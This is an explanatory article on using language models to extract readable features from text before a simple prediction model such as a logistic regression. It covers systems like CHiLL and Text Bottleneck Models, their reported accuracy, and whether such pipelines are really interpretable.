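# Extracting readable features from text with a language model before prediction, and whether this makes the prediction more interpretable

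## What are these pipelines, and what is claimed for them?

A two-stage pipeline makes a prediction from a text in two steps. First, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, reads the text and fills in a value for each feature on a short list. A feature is a named property of a text with a written definition, such as "mentions a deadline". The language model in this step is called the extractor. A second model then makes the prediction from those values alone. This model is usually far simpler than the extractor, often a weighted sum short enough to print on a card. The outcome that the pipeline learns to predict, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, is called the label.

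The design is a response to a practical complaint about older ways of feeding text to a simple model. A "bag of words" turns each text into word counts, which gives a very large number of features, one per word. An embedding turns the text into several hundred numbers, none of which has a name. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) set out to learn if-then rules about scientific abstracts. They argue that word counts lead to over-specific rules and that embeddings make rules practically impossible. So they had a language model grade each abstract for rigor, novelty, replicability and a few other qualities, and learned rules based on those grades.

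Some of these systems run the language model on the user's own hardware (a "local model") rather than through an outside company's service. This matters most when the texts are medical records or private correspondence.

### One email, three questions

Write x for the text and f₁(x), …, fₘ(x) for the m values that the extractor assigns. If the second model is a logistic regression, a common choice, the prediction is

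P(label = yes | x) = σ(w₀ + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₘfₘ(x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training sets a weight for each feature and the intercept w₀, the score of a text for which every answer is no. The function σ converts the score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 for large positive scores and 0 for large negative ones. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) write their model in exactly this form in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, though they note that other second models would also work.

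Suppose a company wants to predict whether a customer who has emailed a complaint will take it to a regulator. The extractor answers three yes/no questions about the email.

| Feature | Answer | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a deadline | yes (1) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cites a law | no (0) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reports earlier contact | yes (1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Intercept | | | −1.5 |
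| Total | | | 0.1 |

A score of 0.1 gives a probability of about 0.52. If the answer about the deadline changes to no, the score falls to −1.1 and the probability to about 0.25. Anyone can check this with a pocket calculator. The prediction depends only on the three answers, so a furious email and a courteous one get the same prediction if their answers are the same.

The answers in the table are hard values, either yes or no. An extractor can also return a soft value, such as its probability of "yes". A soft value of 0.6 for the deadline question would contribute 0.72 instead of 1.2, and with the other answers unchanged, the predicted probability would be about 0.41. Soft values preserve the extractor's uncertainty, but their meaning is less clear. Feng and colleagues give the example of a bird without a gray breast. A person would record 0 for "gray breast", while a soft extractor might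 return 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a gray head. The second model can use that 0.2, which can lead to leakage. Leakage means that feature values carry information about the label that the feature's definition does not cover.

### From coding sheets to language models

Social scientists were turning texts into named features long before they had computers. In content analysis, researchers write a codebook that defines each category, coders read the texts and record which categories apply, and the researchers then analyze the codes statistically. Good practice is to have at least two coders work independently and to publish a measure of how well they agree.

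The idea also draws on risk scores. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted whether inmates would succeed on parole from 21 facts about each inmate, scoring each fact one point or zero. Among inmates with the best scores, 98% succeeded, compared with 24% of those with the worst. Lenders still use similar methods. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-scoring company FICO trains logistic regressions on inputs such as the number of late payments, and gives interpretability as a reason.

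The modern name for these pipelines, "concept bottleneck models", comes from computer vision. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied predictors of the form f(g(x)), in which g maps an image to a set of human-named concepts and f maps the concepts to the prediction. The concepts are called a bottleneck because the input can affect the output only through them. One task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays by first predicting ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs. Another was to tell 200 bird species apart by first predicting 112 attributes, such as wing color. They acknowledged that the idea was older. Other researchers had built such systems in 2009 to recognize faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon beat them on accuracy.

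Koh and colleagues turned a standard neural network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to match the number of concepts and training that layer to predict the human annotations. From the start, these models passed concept scores or probabilities to the second stage, an encoding that *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls "soft".

That recipe needs people to annotate the training examples with concept values as well as labels. From 2023, language models made the concept annotation optional. *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) used a model that fits on one graphics card to answer a radiologist's questions about x-ray reports. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Classification with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write the questions as well as answer them. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) also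 aims for predictions that people can audit, but criticizes many of its predecessors for depending on a fixed set of concepts or on a single concept stage near the output.

Annotated concepts let researchers check how often a model's concept values are right. Koh and colleagues had these annotations and found that their bird models got only about 3% of attributes wrong on new photographs. They write that if concept accuracy is low, nobody should expect edits to the concepts to mean much. A team that gets its concept values by asking a general-purpose language model questions cannot measure this accuracy unless it collects annotations separately. McInerney and colleagues did so for the x-ray questions, using 50 reports that their radiologist annotated by hand.

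### Five claims

The papers tend to make several claims in one breath, since a single small formula seems to deliver them all.

The most basic claim is that each prediction breaks down into named parts. In the email example, the deadline adds 1.2 and the earlier contact adds 0.4, with no remainder. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) make this claim most fully in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*. For any prediction, a user of their system can inspect ten feature definitions, the ten values for that case, and the coefficients that connect them to the outcome. They call the resulting decision logic "fully auditable". Ludan and colleagues also ask the extractor for the text snippets that support each value.

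A related claim is that the weights show what matters to the model across all cases. In the credit-risk model of Butler and colleagues, heavy use of revolving credit has an average absolute weight of 0.652 and an extreme installment burden has 0.050, so a reader can quickly see which of the two moves predictions more. Lipton urges some caution about such readings. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

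Another claimed benefit is that a person can compare each feature value with the text and object if it is wrong. Butler and colleagues say that a credit officer can check every feature in their credit model against the applicant's report. This is plausible because the features are thresholds on numbers, such as "Number Of Satisfactory Trades < 15". But it is an easy case, since the texts in that experiment are tables of credit data written out in words, and a few lines of ordinary code could have computed the same values. One feature that Balek and colleagues use, whether an abstract shows low, medium or high novelty, is harder to check because two competent readers may well disagree about it.

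A person who can find a wrong value can also correct it and let the second model recompute. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. On the knee x-rays, where grades run from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in one version, trained to favor the final grade heavily over the concepts, using the true values made predictions slightly worse. The corrections came from the dataset's annotations, not from a doctor at work.

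Koh and colleagues note that correcting a feature's value is also different from changing the world. Switching the deadline answer to "no" shows how the model responds, but not whether the customer would have behaved differently without a deadline. Balek and colleagues come closer to conflating the two. They derive "action rules" from their features, one of which associates higher novelty and replicability with a better expert rating, and they suggest rewording an abstract accordingly. Rewording may well change the extractor's grade, but it doesn't make the research more novel.

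The last claim, aimed at lawyers and regulators, is that a rule of this kind satisfies people who must give reasons. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must explain a refusal of credit. Butler and colleagues show how their model's output would read as such an explanation, citing high revolving debt and a history of insolvency. They add that legal validity would require audits for fairness, for proxy discrimination and by domain experts, none of which they attempted. Lipton, writing about European rules that let people contest automated decisions, says a useful explanation should rest on falsifiable propositions, and there should be a way to change the decision if they are false. "The email mentions a deadline" meets the first condition rather well, but whether anyone can change the decision depends on the organization that runs the model.

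Authors sometimes credit the feature layer with more than it does. Butler and colleagues asked a language model to judge credit risk directly, and it called 81% of applicants risky in a test set where only half were. Counting the model's answers is enough to reveal this bias. Butler and colleagues write that the interpretable feature layer exposes it, but that layer belongs to a different classifier.

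### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the word covered several distinct ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as an ill-defined concept and sorts models by the three kinds of transparency that Lipton proposed: whether a person can work through the whole model, whether each of its parts makes sense separately, and whether the training procedure is well understood. For two-stage pipelines, it helps to distinguish four meanings of interpretability.

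A pipeline is readable if a person understands the feature names and the rule that combines them. This is close to Lipton's second kind of transparency, decomposability, which requires the inputs themselves to be interpretable. A feature with a clear name meets this condition only if its values measure what the name describes.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but wrong explanation. They also argue that a design described as "inherently interpretable" should not be trusted until someone verifies that claim. Asking people whether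 the explanation looks sensible does not verify this, because it measures plausibility.

A third meaning is that a person can predict what the system will do. Lipton's test is whether someone could work through every calculation in reasonable time, which a linear model with too many inputs would fail. Among these pipelines, Feng and colleagues often use about five features, Butler and colleagues use ten, and McInerney and colleagues use 105 for their x-ray reports. There is no standard protocol for measuring how well people can predict a system's output, but *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) scored people on multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. For a pipeline, the score would depend heavily on what people are shown. If they see the extractor's three answers about the email, they only have to do arithmetic, but if they see only the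 email, they must first guess those answers.

Finally, a feature is checkable if an independent reader, given the definition and the text, assigns the same value. Content analysts hold their coders to this standard. The reader doesn't need to understand how the extractor works.

### A transparent rule over opaque readings

The explanation "The model gave a high probability because the email mentions a deadline" contains two claims. The first is that the score rose by 1.2 because the deadline feature had the value 1. This is true by construction, since the score is a weighted sum of the features. The second is that the feature had the value 1 because the email mentions a deadline. This claim is about a language model with perhaps billions of parameters, and the weights in the sum don't help to check it. The extractor may have returned 1 because the email was in capital letters and sounded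 urgent. If urgent emails do tend to end up with the regulator, the mistake might even improve accuracy, and nobody looking at test scores would notice.

The prediction stage can be completely transparent while the extraction stage remains a black box. Feng and colleagues describe the general design as black-box algorithms that feed a "fully transparent" model. McInerney and colleagues list as limitations that inference of the features "remains opaque" and that it is generally hard to verify that the extractor is predicting the intended feature. Running the language model locally gives its user access to the parameters but does not explain what they do.

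Older evidence supports this worry, at least for images. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of the input drove the concept values and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Those networks were trained on the task in question, and a language model that answers a plainly worded question may behave better. Still, the result shows that a concept's name guarantees little about what determines its value.

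The best defense of these pipelines is that human coders are opaque too. Lipton remarks that people have none of the forms of transparency he defines, and content analysts have worked for decades without knowing how a coder reaches a judgment, because a second coder can read the same text and disagree. By that standard, the extractor need not be transparent as long as its outputs can be checked and someone checks them. Checking works well for deadlines and citations of law, and less well for rigor or novelty. This standard also makes checking part of the method. Butler and colleagues present their decision logic as auditable, but warn that a miscalibrated extractor can corrupt it and that extraction accuracy needs to be validated separately from the accuracy of the final prediction.

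## How does a local model turn a text into feature values?

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To get a feature value, a pipeline prompts the model with the text and a question, then takes the value from the model's prediction of what comes next. The rest of the extraction stage deals with long texts, long lists of questions and untidy answers.

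CHiLL, the 2023 system for x-ray reports, uses about the simplest method for turning text into feature values. McInerney and colleagues also applied it to hospital notes and reported how well each stage worked, which makes it a good worked example. Their extractor was Flan-T5-XXL, an openly available model trained to follow written instructions. It ran on one graphics card with 46 gigabytes of memory and was given no examples of correct answers (zero-shot).

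### From a question to a number

For hospital notes, each question was "Does this mean the patient has ...?", with the written description of a diagnosis filling the blank. For x-ray reports, a radiologist on the team wrote 105 questions, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?"

The hard value is 1 if "yes" is the most probable next token and 0 otherwise. The soft value compares only two tokens:

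soft value = p("yes") / (p("yes") + p("no")).

In the complaint email example, suppose the model answers the deadline question with a probability of 0.30 for "yes", 0.20 for "no", and 0.35 for "The", the start of a longer answer. The soft value is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6. The hard value is 0 because "The" is more probable than "yes". A hard value of 0 may therefore simply mean that the model was about to answer in a full sentence.

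A soft value of 0.6 means that "yes" is right six times in ten only if the model is well calibrated, which someone has to check against annotated texts. Soft values also risk leakage.

### Texts that are too long

CHiLL splits each text into chunks of at most 512 tokens and uses up to four of them. It asks every question about every chunk and keeps the highest value for each feature. This makes sense for "Does this patient have a pacemaker?", because one mention anywhere is enough. It works less well for other questions on the radiologist's list, such as "Does this patient have clear lungs?", where one reassuring passage would outweigh a later passage that describes a shadow.

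Taking the maximum also makes a wrong yes more likely as the number of chunks grows. If the extractor wrongly answers yes for 5% of chunks, and the errors are independent, a four-chunk document gets a wrong yes about 19% of the time.

Newer models can often read a whole document at once. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, worked with Korean stroke records that averaged 1,421 tokens. Their model could read 4,096 tokens at once, so they gave it each record whole. The facts they wanted were scattered across each record, and splitting a record could have separated a diagnosis from the sentence that qualified it.

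### One question at a time, or the whole list?

CHiLL runs the model once per question per chunk. An x-ray report that fits in one chunk takes 105 runs for 105 questions, and a four-chunk hospital note takes 48 runs for 12 questions. The alternative is to put all the questions in one prompt.

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested how the number of questions in a prompt affects accuracy, using tweets that trained coders had labeled on four variables. They lengthened the list with plausible extra questions, about sarcasm for example. With ten questions, seven of the eight models stayed within 2.2 percentage points of their accuracy with one question. With 25 questions, those seven lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points, and the eighth, GPT-5-nano, lost 15.5. A four-question prompt padded with filler text to the length of the 25-question prompt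 gave the same accuracy as the short four-question prompt, so the number of questions caused the loss, not the length of the prompt. Tweets are short, though, and the team used the models through their providers' services. A small local model reading several pages of notes may lose more accuracy.

When a model answers several questions in one reply, its earlier answers can influence its later ones. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for researchers in public administration, cites evidence of this "anchoring" and recommends one question per call where cost allows. Anchoring matters more when people are supposed to read the features. The value of "mentions a deadline" could change because someone added an unrelated question above it, and a reader couldn't tell this from the feature's definition.

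### Getting an answer that software can read

A reply with many answers has to follow a fixed format, usually JSON, in which each value appears next to its name. Models don't always produce the required format. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) lists variable output formats among the barriers to clinical use. In tests of *Lot Machine* (2026), a system that extracts item descriptions from auction catalogs, compressed models running locally produced no valid JSON when they were merely prompted to use it.

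A model may fail to give a usable answer even to a yes-or-no question. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) asked 46 models about conditions in hospital notes and used another model to convert the free-text replies to yes or no. For one older model, Qwen 1 14B, 65% of the replies were missing or unusable. A pipeline that dropped those cases without reporting it would appear far more accurate than it was.

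The usual remedy is constrained decoding. At each step, software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so they add up to 1. CHiLL computes its soft value the same way, allowing only the tokens "yes" and "no".

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding harms the answers. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that it need not. If Z is the share of probability that the constraint leaves on the way to the correct answer, that answer's probability goes from p to p/Z, which is at least p because Z is at most 1. In their tests on open models, constrained output matched or beat unconstrained output when the prompt and format were the same. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a JSON grammar lowered accuracy by 25.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 1.2 for Qwen3-8B.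 Asking for JSON in the prompt made much less difference.

One possible explanation is that many models answer better after writing out some reasoning, which a grammar that allows only the final fields prevents. The proof assumes the reasoning stays the same, so it would not cover such a loss. The effect varies enough between models that a team should measure it on its own extractor.

### How well CHiLL worked

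McInerney and colleagues used logistic regression as the second model in all four of their tasks. Three of the tasks were to predict outcomes from hospital notes: readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, and a set of diagnoses that they call phenotypes. Ten of the features for these tasks were the most common ICD diagnosis codes in the training data. Two more came from broader questions about whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. Hospitals had already assigned the ICD codes, so the team could compare the extractor's answers with the real codes and also train the second model on the real codes. The fourth task was to sort x-ray reports into 12 categories, such as fracture and pneumonia, using the radiologist's 105 questions.

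The extractor's answers matched the diagnosis codes well above chance, but not as closely as those of systems trained for the task. Mukherjee and colleagues put CHiLL's average F1 score at about 0.42. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that the extractor finds), and a perfect score is 1. Some of the shortfall may come from the codes, which often don't match what the notes describe. The soft values did much better on the 50 x-ray reports that the radiologist annotated by hand.

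The table gives the AUROC for each final prediction. TF-IDF is a bag of words that gives more weight to rarer words, and BERT is an older, smaller kind of language model that the team trained on each task.

| Input to the prediction | Phenotypes | Readmission | Death | X-ray categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHiLL, soft values | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| CHiLL, hard values | 0.669 | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
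| Real diagnosis codes | 0.798 | 0.645 | 0.697 | – |
| TF-IDF, 30,000 words | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
| BERT | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |
| Flan-T5-XXL asked for the outcome directly | 0.711 | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |

McInerney and colleagues describe the extracted features as comparable to the real codes. This is fair for readmission, where the gap is within the margin of error. The real codes were clearly better for predicting phenotypes, but the phenotypes were themselves derived from such codes. CHiLL was better for predicting deaths, though about half of its lead came from the two broader questions, and asking whether a condition is life-threatening is similar to asking whether the patient will die.

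CHiLL did worse than BERT and the 30,000-word model on every task. The x-ray comparison is somewhat unfair to CHiLL because an automatic labeler produced the categories from the wording of the reports, which often includes the category's name. A word-count model limited to 100 words, which is closer to CHiLL in size, scored slightly below it on all four tasks.

Switching from soft values to hard values, which are the easiest to read, lowered AUROC by between 0.023 (for readmission) and 0.088 (for deaths).

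### Did the weights make medical sense?

The radiologist had marked in advance which features should support each x-ray category. McInerney and colleagues then ranked the features by their learned weights and measured how often a marked feature ranked above an unmarked one. The average was 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. In five of the 12 categories, the radiologist had marked the feature with the highest weight. For lung opacity the score was 0.29, well below chance.

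Some odd weights probably came from the data. A dark area at the top of the lung suggests air around the lung, which can cause part of the lung to collapse. It should therefore count toward the category for partial collapse, but the model gave it a negative weight. The team suspects that radiologists who find something as urgent as air around the lung often don't report the less urgent partial collapse. If so, the weight reflects how radiologists write reports. Other odd weights probably came from the extractor. Hardening of the coronary arteries was a top predictor of readmission when the language model supplied the features, but not when the real codes did. A reader who has only the weights can't tell which source an error came from.

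The most encouraging result comes from a single report, for which the model predicted edema (fluid in the lungs) although the report was labeled as having none. The radiologist looked at the features that contributed most, including "alveolar fluid", and found that they described the report accurately, although they more often indicate pneumonia. After rereading the report, the radiologist concluded that the prediction was right and the label was wrong. The named features helped an expert check a surprising prediction, but the team had picked this report because edema seemed to apply, and the expert had written the questions. In another example, the prediction of pneumonia was correct, but the second model counted consolidation, a typical sign of pneumonia that the extractor had correctly found, as evidence against it.

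Because feature values are hard to verify, McInerney and colleagues recommend questions that a clinician can answer by looking at the record, such as whether the heart is enlarged. A question about whether the patient is at risk of death is unsuitable because the answer is itself a prediction. They also doubt that clinicians in a hurry would check the values, and warn that an explanation can make clinical sense even when the feature values behind it are false. They consider the system "far from ready to deploy".

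### How accurate is extraction now?

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have improved since 2023. In the benchmark by Mukherjee and colleagues, each model checked 380 hospital notes for 29 conditions, answering one question per call. Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 0.725, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.707. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a powerful laptop, scored 0.634. These scores aren't directly comparable with CHiLL's 0.42, because people labeled these notes by hand, while CHiLL's labels came from diagnosis codes. The newest of the 46 models was well over a year old when the study appeared, so the best current ones may do better.

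Llama 3.1 8B, with an F1 of 0.634, found 76% of the conditions that were present, but only 54% of its "yes" answers were right. Small models tend to answer yes too often. The smallest Qwen 1.5 model found every condition, but its precision was 15.1%. Conditions were present in about 15% of all cases, so it must have answered yes almost every time, and such a feature gives the second model no useful information. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in notes from a Calgary hospital, where Llama 3.2 3B found 97% of the conditions but only about 40% of its positive answers were correct.

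Accuracy also depends heavily on the question. Across the Llama models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, the average F1 was 0.77 for hypertension and 0.12 for drug abuse. An extractor's overall accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of its accuracy on any one feature.

How well a model extracts features also depends on the kind of text. In *Who labels best?*, a 2026 study of CT reports on blood clots in the lung, open-weight models had an F1 of up to 0.98, the same as versions of GPT-4. The reports followed a template, so the models mostly had to find information that was already organized.

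Kim and colleagues needed several steps to reach high accuracy on messier records. They trained Llama 3 8B further on 450 annotated records and compressed it to fit on an Apple workstation. Its first answers were 64.9% accurate. Simple rules, such as rejecting a stroke score outside the range from 0 to 42, raised this to 74.8%. Next, software retrieved the most relevant passages for each value and had the model verify its answer against them, which raised accuracy to 86.0%. Finally, clinicians reviewed about a quarter of the records, and accuracy reached 97.0%. The best model for predicting disability three months after the stroke from these values had an AUROC of 0.816.

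Only 9% of the errors the clinicians identified were inventions with no basis in the record. Most came from ambiguous wording, from expressions of time such as "hypertension diagnosed several years ago", or from abbreviations such as "CA", which could mean cancer or cardiac arrest. Checking that the relevant words occur in the record would not catch errors like these.

### What running the model locally gives, and what it doesn't

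The most obvious benefit of a local model is privacy. *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care* (Pilz, Gebert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ran Llama 3.1 8B offline on a laptop in two German nursing homes, so no resident's notes had to leave the building. The model read nurses' notes and filled in 12 facts about each resident, such as whether they feared falling or used a walking aid. Nurses corrected the answers, and the system then applied hand-written rules to recommend care measures.

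A local model also stays the same until its user changes it. A provider can update or withdraw a hosted model, which would be a problem for a pipeline whose second model was trained on the old extractor's answers. Users also control a local model's settings, whereas two of the OpenAI models that Pipal and colleagues tested could run only at a temperature of 1, which makes the choice of each token partly random. The same email could then get different feature values on different days. Kim and colleagues kept training their local model on the clinicians' corrections, so they had to log each version to be able to go back to an earlier one.

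Finally, users of a local model can read the token probabilities that soft values require and inspect the model's internal workings. McInerney and colleagues cite the ability to inspect a model as an advantage over closed models, which don't allow this, but CHiLL uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

Asking the model for evidence helps explain its answers, which access to the model alone doesn't do. Pilz and colleagues required the model to support each answer with a verbatim quotation from the notes. The nurses fully agreed with 76% of its 219 answers and rejected 16%. In the remaining 8%, they accepted the value but not the justification, so a correct answer can come with a poor reason. The 76% may be too high, because the nurses saw the model's answers before making their own judgments. Software can confirm that a quotation occurs in the text, as Mukherjee and colleagues did,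 but this doesn't show that the quoted sentence led to the answer.

The available hardware also limits which models can be run locally. Mukherjee and colleagues ran most of their open-weight models on a government computing cluster, and the largest one through Amazon. A nursing home with one laptop can't count on the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Cheaper ways to get the values

Answering many questions about each text takes a lot of computation, even when each answer is short. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) present QA-Emb, which represents a text by the answers to a long list of yes/no questions about it. They used it to predict brain activity in people listening to stories, from the ten words each person had just heard. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, and two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered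 them. Reproducing all the experiments takes about four days on 64 graphics processors.

To reduce computation, Benara and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, to imitate the answers of one of the larger models. It answers all 674 questions in one pass. On new stories it gave the same answer as the larger model 88.5% of the time, and the average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.111. They point out that each prediction draws on many questions and many snippets of text, which dilutes individual errors. Those errors still matter to someone who reads the answers for a single snippet.

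A model trained to imitate a larger one also learns its mistakes. Benara and colleagues tested the larger models on 54 sets of labeled texts and found fairly high accuracy on average. But accuracy was close to chance on "Is the input about math research?" because the texts whose correct answer was "no" came from other quantitative fields, and the models labeled most of them "yes."

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea at a much larger scale in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*. They estimated that having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about 8.8 million articles would cost $244,551. Their alternative computes an ordinary embedding of each article and applies a small classifier for each question, which reduces the cost to about $41. The classifiers reproduced 96% of the language model's answers. That figure may overstate how accurate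 the classifiers are, because the team designed each question to get a "yes" from only a small group of texts, and a classifier that always output "no" could agree with the language model much of the time.

*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) has 13,914 questions at its most detailed level. To make this manageable for a reader, the system can merge specific questions into broader ones, such as several about kinds of insects into one about insects. It records "yes" when the predicted probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold, and it performed best with a threshold of about 0.3, so a recorded "yes" can mean that "no" was more likely. These systems still turn the text into an ordinary embedding, which the feature layer was meant to replace, and then turn that embedding into a list of named answers.

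Another approach uses the language model only once, to write code. In *Long Text to Predictive Features* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes short programs that each compute a number from a text, and a search keeps those that improve predictions. The programs then run in milliseconds without a language model. Across four datasets, this method improved AUROC by 0.007 to 0.036 over the best alternative in the main comparison. A lender has deployed the programs in five credit-risk applications, where they separated good from bad borrowers better than hand-designed features in every monthly comparison. The second model there is a large collection of decision trees, which is harder to read than a weighted sum.

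Code removes the uncertainty about how a value was produced. One deployed program counts discourse particles, small filler words, in the transcript of a call with a borrower. In Dai and colleagues' example, a transcript of 1,647 characters contained 32 particles, or 0.0194 per character. This was below the program's threshold of 0.0629, so the program returned −0.0775. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same result. It is much less clear what the number indicates about the borrower, and the program can't distinguish a borrower who promises to pay from one who refuses.

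For more concrete features, hand-written rules can label the cases they are able to handle, and a language model can label the rest. In *Who labels best?*, rules alone had an F1 of 0.81 on the CT reports. When the researchers sent only the cases that the rules could not handle to a language model, accuracy reached 99.8%, and the job took 1 hour instead of the 8.1 hours that open-weight models typically needed on their own.

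## How are the features chosen?

Extraction starts from a finished list of questions. The list limits what the prediction model can learn, and it is most of what a reader sees in the explanation of a prediction. Experts can write the questions, or a language model can propose them all at once. A search can also build the list, either by adding questions where the current model makes errors or by following a statistical rule backed by a proof.

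### Written by experts, or proposed in one pass

An expert's list of features, like the radiologist's questions in CHiLL, is written in its readers' vocabulary, and the expert can say in advance which answers should raise a prediction. But the list can be incomplete, because experts leave out whatever they don't expect to matter.

A language model can write a list of features in a minute, but a one-time list tends to predict less well than one that someone revises. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a system in which a language model searches for questions to use as features and a team of clinicians and data scientists corrects the search after each round. The paper compares HACHI with one-time lists on two tasks, using AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing).

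In the first task, the model read emergency-department notes and predicted which children with a head injury would be diagnosed with traumatic brain injury. PECARN, the most widely used rule for deciding which of these children need a CT scan, scored 0.75 when a language model extracted its factors from the notes. A longer one-time list, which combined factors that PECARN's designers had considered with suggestions from the medical AI service OpenEvidence, scored 0.88. HACHI's final list of five questions scored 0.91.

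The second task was to predict kidney injury after surgery. Ten questions from HACHI scored 0.73, and thirty that OpenEvidence proposed in one go scored 0.70, so the shorter list, which is easier to read, was also more accurate. The gap was wider on patients from a later period, where HACHI's questions scored 0.76 and OpenEvidence's scored 0.67. The later period is the fairer test because the team had revised its questions after seeing results from the earlier one.

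### Text Bottleneck Models: adding features where the model fails

Text Bottleneck Models (TBMs), a 2023 system by Ludan and colleagues, start with no features and add one at a time. GPT-4 writes each feature as a record with six parts. The table shows a shortened version of a product review example from the prompt.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | Build Quality |
| Description | Craftsmanship, durability and overall construction, including materials and design |
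| Question | What does the review say about the build quality of the product? |
| Allowed answers | Positive, negative, uncertain, not applicable |
| Guide to the answers | "Positive" if the review mentions sturdiness, durability, good materials and so on |
| Scoring | Positive +1, negative −1, uncertain 0, not applicable 0 |

A full record is more readable than a bare name because it shows what counts as a positive answer. The scoring loses some of this detail, since a 0 can mean that the review doesn't mention build quality, that it both praises and criticizes the build quality, or that the software couldn't parse the extractor's reply.

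To find a new feature, the system looks for texts that the existing features don't distinguish. Suppose the features so far are atmosphere and food quality. A three-star restaurant review praises both but complains about a limited menu, while a five-star review praises everything. Both reviews have the values (+1, +1), so the second model must predict the same rating for both. A feature for menu variety would separate them.

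Each round has four steps:

1. For every training text, software finds the ten texts with the most similar feature values and averages the second model's error over that group. It selects the 20 texts whose groups have the highest error. (The first round has no features to compare, so it uses random texts.)
2. GPT-4 receives these texts with their labels, a description of the task and the existing features, and proposes one new feature that would help to separate the labels.
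3. A further prompt repairs ambiguous questions and invalid formatting.
4. GPT-4 assigns values for the new feature, and software retrains the second model. The feature stays only if it improves performance on 100 random training texts by more than a set threshold.

After 30 rounds, the list has at most 30 features. The acceptance test uses the same training set as the proposals, so it can accept features that fit chance patterns in that set. When Ludan and colleagues cut the training set to 50 restaurant reviews, performance on new reviews peaked at around five features in all three runs and then fell. One run added a feature called "Menu Misrepresentation", which never appeared in five runs on the full training set.

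### How accurate and how sound were the features?

Ludan and colleagues tested TBMs on 12 datasets, most of them with 250 training texts. The table shows their average results for each type of task. "Fine-tuned" models received further training on the same training texts, and GPT-4's prompt included up to ten labeled examples. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier, used here with word counts.

| Method | Reviews, poems and sentence pairs (4 datasets, accuracy) | Star ratings and hate-speech scores (3 datasets, mean squared error, lower is better) | News, science and patents (5 datasets, accuracy) |
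|---|---|---|---|
| TBM | 0.890 | 0.713 | 0.714 |
| GPT-4 with ten examples | 0.847 | 0.783 | 0.744 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.891 | 0.593 | 0.815 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.747 | 0.866 | 0.760 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.574 | 1.781 | 0.519 |

TBMs beat Naive Bayes, the only other interpretable method in the comparison, on all 12 datasets. They also have better averages than GPT-4, but that lead comes entirely from the poems in the first column and the hate-speech scores in the second. GPT-4 does better on both sets of star ratings and on four of the five specialized datasets.

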